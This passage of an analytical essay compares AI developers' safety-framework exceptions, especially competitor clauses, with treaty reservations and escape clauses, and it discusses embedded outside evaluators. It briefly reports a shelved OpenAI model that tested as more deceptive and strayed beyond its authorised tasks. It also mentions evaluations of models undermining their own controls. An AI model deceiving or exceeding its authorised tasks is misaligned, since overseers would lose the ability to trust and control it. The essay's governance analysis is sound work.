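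Anthropic may have found that declaration easier to make because it had dropped its promise to pause, so admitting that it had crossed a threshold no longer risked halting its work. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think the company had given in to it. Where Anthropic made the declaration may also have mattered, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, whereas the Risk Report is voluntary. But the amendment came five days after METR's criticism, so either could have prompted it.

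### Restraint that no promise required

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported that month. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

OpenAI's competitor clause was in force at the time, but it permits weaker safeguards without requiring them, so it did not prevent OpenAI from holding the model back. OpenAI based the decision on its judgement of the test results, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that an exception or a disputed phrase played a part. A company with generous exceptions can therefore still hold a model back, at least when a replacement is close. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it probably lost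 weeks rather than its position in the market.

Within three weeks of its threshold finding, Anthropic delayed training its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the delay. The company moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects including alignment. The delay looks like what the in-the-lead scenario would require, but Amodei called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral", which suggests that Anthropic did not consider itself bound by the scenario.

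The delay went further than some observers had expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Others thought the new measures were far too small, especially the 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to improve its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. On that assumption, the 14-day waits would add 84 days in total.

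### Has any company used a competitor clause?

None of these accounts describes a company formally invoking a competitor clause. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, so there would be a record if the company used it. Anthropic dropped its earlier clause in the February 2026 rewrite.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests one reason companies might not use these clauses. OpenAI needed only a passage in a safety report to argue that its framework was ambiguous, but to use its competitor clause, it would have had to meet all the clause's conditions and announce the change.

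Companies may still be using rivals' behaviour as an excuse in ways outsiders can't see, since OpenAI can also take other companies' models into account without announcing it. Evidence of that would have to come from the reasoning OpenAI publishes for its major releases or from evaluators working inside the company.

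## Can one company's exception weaken another's safeguards?

One company's exception can weaken another's safeguards if the other has made its promises depend on what rivals do. This risk is so far hypothetical, since no public account describes a company formally using a competitor clause. Treaty law also ties one party's duties to another's exceptions, but that link is meant to discourage exceptions.

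### Why reciprocity discourages reservations

Under Article 21(1) of the Vienna Convention, a reservation works in both directions. If State A excludes a duty to extradite its own citizens, State B no longer owes A that duty either. Parisi and Ševčenko argue in *Treaty Reservations and the Economics of Article 21 (1)* that this helps explain why states make few reservations to most treaties, even though the law makes reserving easy.

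They model the decision as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. Suppose two states gain the following from an extradition duty:

| | State A gains | State B gains |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the duty | 3 | 3 |
| Only A excludes it | 4 | 1 |
| Only B excludes it | 1 | 4 |
| Both exclude it | 2 | 2 |

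Without reciprocity, A does better by excluding the duty whether B accepts it (4 rather than 3) or not (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both exclude it and end up with 2. Under Article 21(1), a state that excludes the duty automatically frees the other from it, without the other having to retaliate or threaten to. This removes the two middle rows, so each state chooses between 3 with the duty and 2 without it, and accepts.

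In the *Norwegian Loans* case of 1957, Norway used France's own exception against it under the principle of reciprocity. France had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice except over matters that France considered essentially national. When France brought a dispute over loan repayments against Norway, Norway relied on that exception, although Norway's own declaration contained nothing similar, and the Court agreed that it had no jurisdiction. The case involved declarations about the Court's jurisdiction, not treaty reservations, but the same principle of reciprocity applies to both.

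In 1980, 85 percent of multilateral treaties had no reservations, and only 61 treaties had more than three. These figures fit the argument but don't prove it, since some treaties ban reservations and others require too little for anyone to want one.

Reciprocity has no such effect on human rights treaties, which protect a state's own people. Parisi and Ševčenko imagine the Taliban joining the women's convention with a reservation that lets them deny girls an education. If the United States got the same "right" in return, it would gain nothing and the Taliban would lose nothing. Reservations are much more common in human rights treaties, as this account predicts. But reciprocity may not be the whole explanation, because these treaties also touch on sensitive matters of culture and religion, and their drafters often tolerate reservations to attract more members.

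Reciprocity can also fail when states know in advance who will bear the burden. A state joining an extradition treaty can't tell whether it will more often request fugitives or surrender them, but a state with a long coastline knows how a rule on territorial waters will affect it. Fon and Parisi (2006), in *The Economics of Treaty Ratification*, found that Article 21 may not discourage all reservations when incentives differ this way. According to the model in *The Hidden Bias of the Vienna Convention on the International Law of Treaties*, the rule gives a strategic advantage to states that find a treaty burdensome and benefit little from it, because they lose little when their reservations free other states from the same obligations.

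### Which kind of duty is an AI safeguard?

An AI safeguard resembles a human rights duty in whom it protects, but a trade concession in how it affects rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes what happens when one company cuts safety testing to release a model sooner. It gains market position at its rivals' expense, so they cut testing too. All the companies end up in roughly the same relative positions with less safety than they would have preferred, as in the prisoner's dilemma in the table above.

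A competitor clause could therefore deter a rival as Article 21(1) deters a state. If a company expects its rivals to match any cut it makes to its safeguards, it cannot gain a lead by cutting them. This is an inference from the treaty model. It fails if the company cares little about its rivals' safeguards or mainly wants to save money, since it keeps the savings even when its rivals match the cut. The least careful company is most likely to fit that description, so a competitor clause would probably deter it least.

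Article 21(1) also limits the damage to relations between two states, whereas a company that relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival cannot do so only towards that rival. Its users and the public bear the added risk, and every other company with a competitor clause can cite another less protected model as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

### What a company must establish about a rival

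Companies defend these clauses mainly by arguing that their own safeguards do little to reduce total risk once a rival has released a similar model without them.

Safeguards are also expensive. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. A rival that skipped monitoring could run its models about a fifth more for the same money.

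In their October 2025 analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the most detailed study of these clauses, Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitively reasonable. Similarly, in biosecurity, one more laboratory working on a virus that many already handle may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting an airline lower its safety standards because a competitor has had more deaths.

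To use the argument honestly, a company must establish three things:

1. **The rival's model has crossed a capability threshold.** Companies struggle to determine this even for their own models. What a rival publishes may be incomplete, rest on tests that aren't comparable, or exaggerate the model's performance.
2. **The rival's safeguards are weaker.** A rival may keep some of its safeguards secret, and an outsider who tries the model may not detect them all. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, such as filtering dangerous requests or training the model to refuse them. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.
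3. **Relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk.** The company needs to decide what counts as meaningful, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk among the limits of current frameworks.

Even a fairly reliable company could easily get one of these wrong. If it has an 80 percent chance of being right on each point and its errors are independent, it is right on all three only 51 percent of the time. Its errors may also be biased towards relaxing its own safeguards, because a company under commercial pressure has reason to overestimate a rival's model and underestimate the rival's safeguards.

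If OpenAI strictly applies its own clause's standard of rigorous confirmation, it will seldom be able to use the clause without the rival's cooperation.

### When total risk stays level

Whether one company's relaxation adds to total risk depends on the kind of harm. The table follows Williams and colleagues' analysis.

| Harm | What must be true for total risk to stay level | Why it may not be |
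|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Attackers know about the rival's weaker model | They may know only the famous one |
| Deliberate misuse | Attackers can switch to it easily | An open model, for example, may need computers and skills they lack |
| Deliberate misuse | Using both models together gives no extra help | Models often have complementary strengths |
| Accidents | No more people are exposed to a risky model | Relaxing safeguards exposes the company's own users |
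| Loss of control | A second risky model adds nothing | Each model is a separate chance of failure, and several could interact |

Williams and colleagues question whether the conditions on awareness and switching hold, and they think the one on complementary strengths is unlikely to hold. Suppose ten people want a model's help with an attack. If all ten know that a rival's model will help them and can use it, a careful company that relaxes its safeguards doesn't change who can get help. If only three know, relaxing them makes help available to the other seven.

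Suppose each risky model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control. With two such models, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent, even if they never interact.

Accidents show the problem most clearly because their number grows with the number of users. Suppose, using invented figures, that company A has 100 million users and one serious incident per million, while company B has 10 million users and five per million. A then cites B's record to justify relaxing its own safeguards, and A's rate rises to four incidents per million.

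| | A's incidents | B's incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A relaxes | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| After A relaxes | 400 | 50 | 450 |

The total triples, although A is still safer than B. A has kept its safeguards "more protective" than its rival's, as OpenAI's clause requires, but that condition alone did almost nothing to protect the public. The clause also requires that overall risk not meaningfully rise, which would be a far stricter limit. If A treated any rise above 10 percent as meaningful, it could add only 15 incidents, so it could relax its safeguards only from 1 incident per million to 1.15.

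The example does not apply directly to OpenAI's clause, which covers only the company's three tracked capability areas and focuses on very large-scale harm. Everyday accidents such as bad health advice fall outside it. But the arithmetic also applies to misuse if many users try a model opportunistically and few would look for another.

### How the clauses can set one another off

Several companies with competitor clauses can lower their safeguards in turn, each responding to the one before. Williams and colleagues describe this happening suddenly, when a single company abandons its safeguards and many others relax theirs at about the same time, or gradually, through small steps that each look harmless.

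As a second example, suppose companies take ten successive steps, and each step raises total risk by 5 percent. Each company compares the risk just before and after its own step and reasonably calls the difference small. After ten steps, total risk has risen by about 63 percent, because 1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63. If the companies instead used the original risk level as a fixed baseline, they would measure a 10.25 percent increase after the second step, and a company that considered 10 percent meaningful would have to stop there.

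The chain can start without a reckless company. Suppose two companies both score 80 on some measure of safeguards, but each underestimates the other by 10 points. Each follows a rule that allows it to relax its safeguards as long as its score stays just above its rival's.

| Move | What the company believes about its rival | Its own new level |
|---|---|---|
| A relaxes | B is at 70 | 71 |
| B relaxes | A is at 61 | 62 |
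| A relaxes again | B is at 52 | 53 |
| B relaxes again | A is at 43 | 44 |

Each company believes throughout that it is the more careful one. A would have had no reason to change its safeguards if it had known that B's matched them.

Part of such a chain could happen without any announcement. Under the framework that Williams and colleagues reviewed, Meta weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks when it decides how to release one below its critical threshold, which could lead it to accept lighter safeguards. Another company might then count Meta's model as part of the existing risk and relax its own safeguards. Because Meta's threshold also takes other models into account, the second company's release could make Meta's next model look less dangerous.

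Some rivals have weak safety practices. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing overall grades. But a failing grade would not by itself trigger OpenAI's clause, because the rival must also have a model that reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds, and the grades cover much more than safeguards.

Links between companies can raise standards as well, since Anthropic has promised to try to copy competitors' better safeguards when they are affordable.

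### Proof, notice and a floor

If companies start relaxing their safeguards one after another because they wrongly believe a rival is careless, proof of the rival's safeguards would stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic took a first step toward providing such proof in 2025, when they ran a pilot in which they evaluated each other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes wider cooperation on safety research as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. But if the rival really is careless, checking its safeguards does not help, because it gives the other companies the confirmation they need to relax their own.

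Public notice has a similar weakness. If OpenAI announced a change under its clause, customers, regulators and the press could object, but every other company would also learn that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards. Notice slows a chain of such changes only if someone with influence over these companies reacts before the next company lowers its safeguards.

A floor, meaning a minimum level of safeguards that no competitor clause can lower, would work even if a rival were careless. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is not a floor, because the minimum it sets drops when the rival weakens its safeguards. In the example with 150 incidents, a rule that no company may exceed two per million would limit A to 200 incidents whatever B did. It would also require B to cut its incidents from 50 to 20, limiting the total to 220.

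Reciprocity was not enough for the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, so the treaty set something like a minimum standard by banning reservations it did not expressly allow. States had very different coastlines and interests, and they had negotiated the main rules as a package. The American delegation explained that a reservation would let one state "eliminate the 'quid' of another State's 'quo'". Parisi and Ševčenko count 157 states that signed.

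The convention shows that a strict minimum can attract wide membership when each party gains something definite from the whole package. Applying this to AI is an inference, and it would fail if the least careful developers gained too little from a common minimum to accept it. Those developers might accept a minimum only if a government imposed it.

Courts could set a weaker minimum standard by holding companies liable for harm. A company that put a safeguard in place and later removed it would find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the danger. It also could not always avoid liability by blaming its rivals. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to five asbestos mines that each employed the same worker, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but courts in some jurisdictions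 would still hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues do not attempt a full legal analysis, and a court might treat a terrorist's use of two AI models differently.

### When restraint by one company achieves little

Supporters of competitor clauses can reply that there is no shared minimum standard yet, and that until there is, a company that holds back alone achieves little. This is true for some harms. One company's safeguards won't stop an attacker who knows about another company's unprotected model, can use it, and needs no other. Similarly, securing a model against theft achieves little when an equivalent model is easy to get.

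The reply is weakest when the rival's model does not exist yet. OpenAI expects advanced cyber capabilities to spread quickly beyond a few leading American laboratories, but its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which people who protect computer systems can use AI to get ahead of attackers. A safeguard that delays attackers by six months can therefore be worthwhile even if a careless rival catches up soon afterward.

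In August 2026, when early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI did not make either step conditional on what rivals did, even though its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, evidently expected others to catch up. He spoke of the need to prepare for similar development outside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

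For harms that grow with use, the reply also depends on the claim that strict safeguards drive customers to less careful companies. In the example, every million users who leave A for B add four incidents, because B has five per million and A has one. A would have to lose 75 million of its 100 million users to B before staying strict led to 450 incidents, as many as relaxing would cause if nobody moved. Fewer users would have to leave if A's safeguards were closer to B's to begin with, or if B were much more dangerous.

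Where the reply does hold, it supports rules for all developers at least as strongly as an exception for one. A competitor clause frees a company from maintaining a safeguard that no longer works alone, but only common action can make that safeguard work again. OpenAI itself now calls for collective action among the leading companies, combined with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier.

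## Do objections get reservations withdrawn, and who objects to AI companies' exceptions?

States are somewhat more likely to withdraw a reservation when more states have objected to it, and withdrawal is also linked to review by a UN committee. Neither pattern proves that outside pressure caused the withdrawals. Critics also object to AI companies' exceptions, but none has the legal standing of a treaty party. There appears to be no clear case of a company dropping an exception because of criticism.

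An objection usually leaves the reserving state's legal position much as it was, so it is odd that states withdraw reservations at all. *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime* (Boyes, Eldredge, Shannon and colleagues, 2024) examines nine UN human rights treaties between 1966 and 2014 to explain why they do.

### Which states object, and why

Forty states lodged 597 objections to reservations in that period. They often gave more than one reason:

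| Reason for objecting | Objections that gave it | Share of all objections |
|---|---|---|
| The reservation violates the treaty's goal, object, spirit or purpose | 419 | 70% |
| It is vague and raises doubt about the state's commitment | 369 | 62% |
| It puts domestic or religious law above the treaty | 348 | 58% |
| It may set a dangerous precedent or undermine treaty law | 135 | 23% |
| It concerns an essential article | 104 | 17% |
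| The treaty forbids any departure from the article | 18 | 3% |

States complained about vagueness almost as often as they invoked the object and purpose test. Reserving states target demanding provisions more than others, but other states did not object more to those reservations. Objectors may be reacting more to how broadly a state words its reservation, or to the law it cites, than to the burden it avoids.

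The Netherlands (73), Sweden (63), Germany (57), Finland (45) and Norway (40) lodged nearly half of the objections. The United States lodged two. Pakistan received 70 objections, and the ten states with the most received about half of the total. Many of those ten are Muslim-majority countries whose reservations gave priority to Islamic law, so Boyes and colleagues see part of the pattern as a conflict over whether human rights are universal.

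Objecting takes work because someone in a foreign ministry has to read each new reservation, judge it and draft a reply within the time limit. Countries with a human rights division in their foreign ministry object more often. An objection can also strain relations with the reserving state, which gives a government reason to be selective about which states it objects to.

Eldredge and Shannon (2022), in *Social Power and the Politics of Reservations and Objections*, found that states were significantly more likely to object to a reservation when they had more social power over the reserving state. They collected every reservation and objection to the Convention against Torture, and measured each state's social power over each reserving state using the international organisations to which both belonged. Eldredge and Shannon argue that states with more social power object more because their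 objections have more effect.

If they are right, the effect of objections is harder to measure. A reserving state that belongs to many of the same organisations as the Netherlands and Sweden may draw more objections, but it may also face more private pressure and be readier to change anyway. It could then withdraw its reservation for reasons that have little to do with the objections.

### How much pressure seems to help

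Boyes and colleagues used a two-stage model. In the first stage, they paired each country that had ratified a treaty with each of that treaty's provisions that imposed an obligation. This gave 48,415 pairs, of which 629 (1.3 percent) had a reservation. In the second stage, they examined which of those 629 reservations states later withdrew. They linked the stages to correct for a selection effect, since whatever leads a state to file a reservation may also affect whether it withdraws it.

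In the version of the model they trust most, each objection after the first was associated with about a one percentage point higher chance of withdrawal, and the effect levelled off as objections accumulated. A reservation with six objections would therefore be at most about five points more likely to be withdrawn than a reservation with one. The average number of objections was 1.8. A periodic review in the same year was associated with about a 12-point higher chance of withdrawal. These estimates control for democracy, the strength of national human rights institutions and how demanding the provision was.

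Pakistan's reservations to the civil and political rights covenant fit this account. Australia objected that they violated the treaty's purpose and hoped that Pakistan would withdraw them. Many other states also objected. In June 2011 Amnesty International and the International Commission of Jurists publicly urged Pakistan to withdraw the reservations, and it did so later that year. Mauritania also fits. After its first review by the women's convention committee, it accepted a recommendation to amend or withdraw its reservation, and at its second review it reported that it had complied.

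The American reservations to the same covenant do not fit this pattern. Redgwell (1997), in *Reservations to Treaties and Human Rights Committee General Comment No. 24(52)*, lists eleven European states that had objected by the end of 1993, more than double the number of objections that reservations to the covenant had received up to the year before. The United States has withdrawn none of its reservations. It has even kept the one that allows executions for crimes committed by minors, although its Supreme Court made that reservation useless in 2005. This one case is compatible with objections having a small average effect, but it shows how little eleven objections can achieve against a powerful state.

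### Weak points in the estimates

The link between the two stages depends on an instrument, a factor that affects whether a state files a reservation but has no other effect on whether it withdraws one. Boyes and colleagues use the country's legal system. It meets one of these two conditions, since common law countries clearly file more reservations than civil law countries.

The other half is doubtful. Boyes and colleagues write that they cannot conceive of another way a country's legal system could affect withdrawal, but their own data on objections suggest one. Many reservations rest on religious law, and a government that has told its public that a treaty conflicts with Islamic law will find it harder to back down than one that reserved because its prisons were too full to separate juveniles from adults. A common law government might likewise keep a reservation because it fears the precedents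 courts could set without it.

The model also estimates whether the unmeasured factors behind a reservation make a later withdrawal more or less likely. That estimate is positive in the version with objections alone and negative in all four versions that include periodic review. A correction that changes sign when the researchers add one variable is not very reliable. The main findings also held in simpler models limited to provisions with reservations, so they do not depend on the instrument, but those models do not correct for the selection effect.

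The measure of periodic review has a more serious problem. It is 1 if a state was under review "in the year it withdraws a reservation" and 0 otherwise, but a reservation that a state never withdrew has no withdrawal year.

Suppose each state is reviewed once every five years, and states withdraw 20 of 100 reservations at times unrelated to the reviews. About four of those withdrawals will fall in a review year by chance.

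| Score on the review measure | Reservations | Withdrawn | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 0 | 96 | 16 | 17% |

Review appears to determine withdrawal here, even though it had no effect. Boyes and colleagues probably used a less extreme coding, because a measure that predicted withdrawal perfectly would not have produced the finite estimates they report. If so, they must have assigned some year to the reservations that states kept, and the 12-point figure depends on how they chose it.

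A dataset with one row for each reservation in each year would avoid the problem. In the example, one-fifth of the withdrawals would fall in review years, and one-fifth of all years are review years, so reviews would appear to have no effect. If withdrawals really were more frequent in review years, the committee may have persuaded the government, or officials who had already decided to withdraw may have waited for the review so they would get credit.

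The count of objections, which is the highest number a reservation ever drew, is less vulnerable because states must normally object within a year of being notified, and few reservations disappear that fast. A reservation that lasts for decades has more time to draw late objections, which would make objections look slightly less effective than they are.

The model also leaves out reservations to a whole treaty, which are among the broadest that states make. Brunei, for example, made a reservation to anything in the women's convention contrary to its constitution or to Islam, and drew the third-highest number of objections. A yes-or-no measure also misses partial withdrawals. Redgwell notes that in July 1995 Libya replaced its general reservation to the women's convention with more precisely worded ones. The new wording showed other states what Libya was refusing, which answers the complaint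 about vagueness, but Libya still had reservations.

Objections probably help a little in getting reservations withdrawn, especially when they come from influential states. The figure for periodic review is larger, but the evidence behind it is weaker than readers might assume from its size.

### When a court or committee strikes out a reservation

Through severance, a court can remove a reservation that the state has not withdrawn. The European Court of Human Rights did this in *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988). A police board in Lausanne had fined Marlène Belilos for taking part in an unauthorised demonstration, and she complained that no proper court had decided her case. Switzerland relied on an "interpretative declaration" it had made when it joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court treated the declaration as a reservation, found it too vague to be valid, and held Switzerland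 to the full right to a fair hearing.

Switzerland stayed in the Convention, although a proposal to leave narrowly failed in one chamber of its parliament. Switzerland had already accepted the Court's judgments as binding, which gave the Court an advantage that few other bodies have.

The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the civil and political rights covenant, claimed a similar power in its General Comment No. 24 of November 1994. By then 36 percent of the parties had made reservations, some of them sweeping, and according to Redgwell the Committee feared that these would hinder the covenant's implementation and its own work. Other states had seldom objected. Rosalyn Higgins, a member of the Committee, had written of "a collusion to allow penetrating and disturbing reservations to go unchallenged". The Committee concluded that it had to judge reservations itself, and that a state whose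 reservation was invalid would generally remain bound by the covenant without the benefit of that reservation.

The United States, Britain and France formally disagreed with the Committee. The American government argued that its reservations were an integral part of its consent, so if one of them was invalid, the whole ratification might be too. This is a reasonable point about consent, but it also amounts to a threat. The Committee's views are not binding, so it could not make the three governments accept its reading.

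Trinidad and Tobago carried out a threat of that kind. In 1998 it left the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Committee, then rejoined with a reservation that excluded complaints from prisoners under sentence of death. The Committee found the reservation invalid in 1999 and took up a prisoner's case. Trinidad and Tobago left the protocol again in 2000 and has not rejoined, so people on its territory can no longer complain to the Committee about anything.

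Some AI exceptions could be severed and leave a workable document. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, would still contain a complete set of promises without its competitor clause. But severing the clause would require a body with the power to strike it out. California's SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it wrote, including its exceptions, so the Attorney General appears to have no basis for enforcing one part and deleting another. Like Trinidad and Tobago, a company that lost such a case could also withdraw its promise. It would only need to publish a new version of the framework with its reasons. This is an inference from a few treaty cases, and it would fail if customers or legislators punished a company for withdrawing a promise more than voters punish governments for leaving a protocol.

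### Who objects to a company's exception?

Rivals have no formal right to object to an AI company's exception, and they have little reason to object informally. A company with its own competitor clause would invite questions about that clause by objecting. A company without one might benefit from damage to a rival's reputation, but its complaint would look self-interested. Higgins's remark about collusion between states fits this situation fairly well.

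Governments have passed laws that require frameworks, but they have not taken positions on particular exceptions the way the Netherlands does on particular treaty reservations. Most objections have therefore come from commentators, campaigners, evaluators and departing staff.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its firm promise to pause drew one of the most direct objections. Holden Karnofsky had advocated the change, arguing that specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals were better. In response, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part commentary, asks how far the company broke its word and whether it had benefited from people who acted on the old promise. The second question matters even if Anthropic was free to change a voluntary policy. For example, someone may have taken a job at the company because of the promise and cannot easily undo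 that choice.

The objection was part of a public argument, which many treaty reservations never prompt, but Anthropic did not restore the promise in any version it published up to July.

Critics have also accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its policy over the years, including in *What could be more topical on the EAF*. Anthropic published its revisions, so "quietly" is debatable, but the complaint points to a difference from treaties. The UN notifies every party when a state files a reservation, and the period for objecting starts with that notice. To find changes in a safety framework, a reader has to compare the new version with the old one, which may take days, and a vague sentence in a long document is easy to miss.

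A member of staff can object with more knowledge, but also has more to lose. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and judged that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as careful. His criticism applies to the reasoning behind competitor exceptions in general, but it had no visible effect on the wording of any of them. Anthropic promised closer outside scrutiny the same month, but nothing connects that promise to his resignation.

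There is no good evidence that critics persuaded Google DeepMind to delete the line that made its protocols depend on what others did. The line was gone by September 2025, a month before Williams and colleagues published their criticism of such clauses, so that criticism could have caused the deletion only if the company had seen it earlier. Google DeepMind may have responded to private comments, prepared for European rules or rewritten a clumsy sentence.

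Pressure between rivals has also led one company to match another's promise. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, although nobody had objected to an exception of his. OpenAI's programme turned out narrower than he had promised, which led to new objections.

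NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act, but he too concluded that the programme did not meet the pledge. OpenAI had presented it as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House Accord and had not mentioned Altman's promise. On his reading, the company may have replaced a strong promise with a weaker one that it could say it had kept. He hopes the pilot will lead to the stronger version. The pilot began in mid-November, so it is too early to tell whether the criticism will have any effect.

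### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are AI's closest equivalent to a treaty's periodic review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or commercial rivals, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. The team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

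OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November. The document also sets out protocols for the scope of their work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

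| | UN treaty committee | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | States, by election | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| How long | Repeated while the state is a party | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What they see | Mainly the state's own reports | Internal systems, with employee-like access | Training, tests and internal use, within an agreed scope | Internal alignment tests, on site |
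| Publication | Committee publishes its conclusions | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Independent, though OpenAI can ask for a delay | Independent, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Not by the state | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Exceptions | May recommend withdrawal | No stated power to judge them | Outside the announced topics | Outside the announced topics |

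Treaty committees are independent but poorly informed, since they depend largely on what a state reports about itself. AI evaluators can learn more if they work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise earlier, during internal use, and weaknesses in the procedures around the model, such as monitors that do not cover every deployment. An evaluator inside the company can look for both, but is less independent than a treaty committee because the company grants the access and can end it.

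Anthropic's power to redact has already shrunk. The company could have vetoed Jurkovic and colleagues' review of its August report, though they expected different terms in future. Under the October terms, Anthropic has no veto over the embedded METR team's reports. Its other evaluators get less access than that team and weaker rights to publish. The end of the veto is probably the closest any company has come to withdrawing an exception, although the veto limited outside scrutiny, not a safeguard. It is unknown whether the change came about because of critics, METR's own bargaining or Anthropic's wish to look credible before its stock market listing.

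An evaluator can also make redactions visible. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Apollo Research negotiated a comparable right at OpenAI to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Such notices show outsiders roughly where the gap is, as a precisely worded reservation does.

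None of this gives an evaluator authority over the exceptions themselves. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's pledge that evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". An evaluator with that task could check whether an exception's conditions were met, such as whether Anthropic really lacked clear evidence about its rivals, but the task doesn't include deciding whether the exception should exist. The Human Rights Committee claimed the right to decide both questions for treaty reservations and met resistance only on the second.

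Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check even on adherence. It has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

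The point about authority is hard to answer, but the one about social ties is less clear-cut if treaty research is any guide. Eldredge and Shannon found that states object more where they have social power over the reserving state, and METR's closeness to Anthropic might make the company listen. But an evaluator depends on the company for access, whereas an objecting state does not depend on the reserving state in this way. An evaluator close to a company may also prefer to raise a problem in private. The comparison holds only if METR can risk annoying Anthropic, and its criticism of the August report is some evidence that it can.

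OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's promises to delay both depend on evidence about rivals, which METR could eventually help to supply through its presence at both companies. An evaluator with access to both could compare their safeguards and report only the result. It would need permission to use what it learned at one company to judge the other, and both have strong commercial reasons to refuse.

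## Would promises without exceptions bind companies more firmly?

Promises without exceptions would probably not bind AI companies more firmly, because a company that finds a promise too burdensome can rewrite the document that contains it. Research on treaties suggests that an exception can help a promise last, but only if abandoning the promise would be harder than using the exception, and companies can easily abandon promises in their safety frameworks. The best-documented example of an abandoned promise is Anthropic's promise to pause, which lasted from September 2023 to February 2026.

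### The price of using an escape clause

Governments sign trade agreements without knowing how much pressure a recession or a failing industry will later put on them to raise tariffs. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001) modelled an escape clause that lets a government under unusual pressure suspend its obligations for a while and then return to them. The clause makes governments readier to sign and gives them less reason to abandon the agreement. Using it has to carry a penalty, because otherwise governments would use it constantly and little cooperation would remain. But if the penalty is too high, they never use it, and the agreement may collapse in the first crisis.

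Suppose a government would gain 2 points by breaking a tariff promise in an ordinary year and 40 by breaking it in a crisis, and would lose 30 if the agreement ended for good.

| Price of using the clause | Ordinary year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
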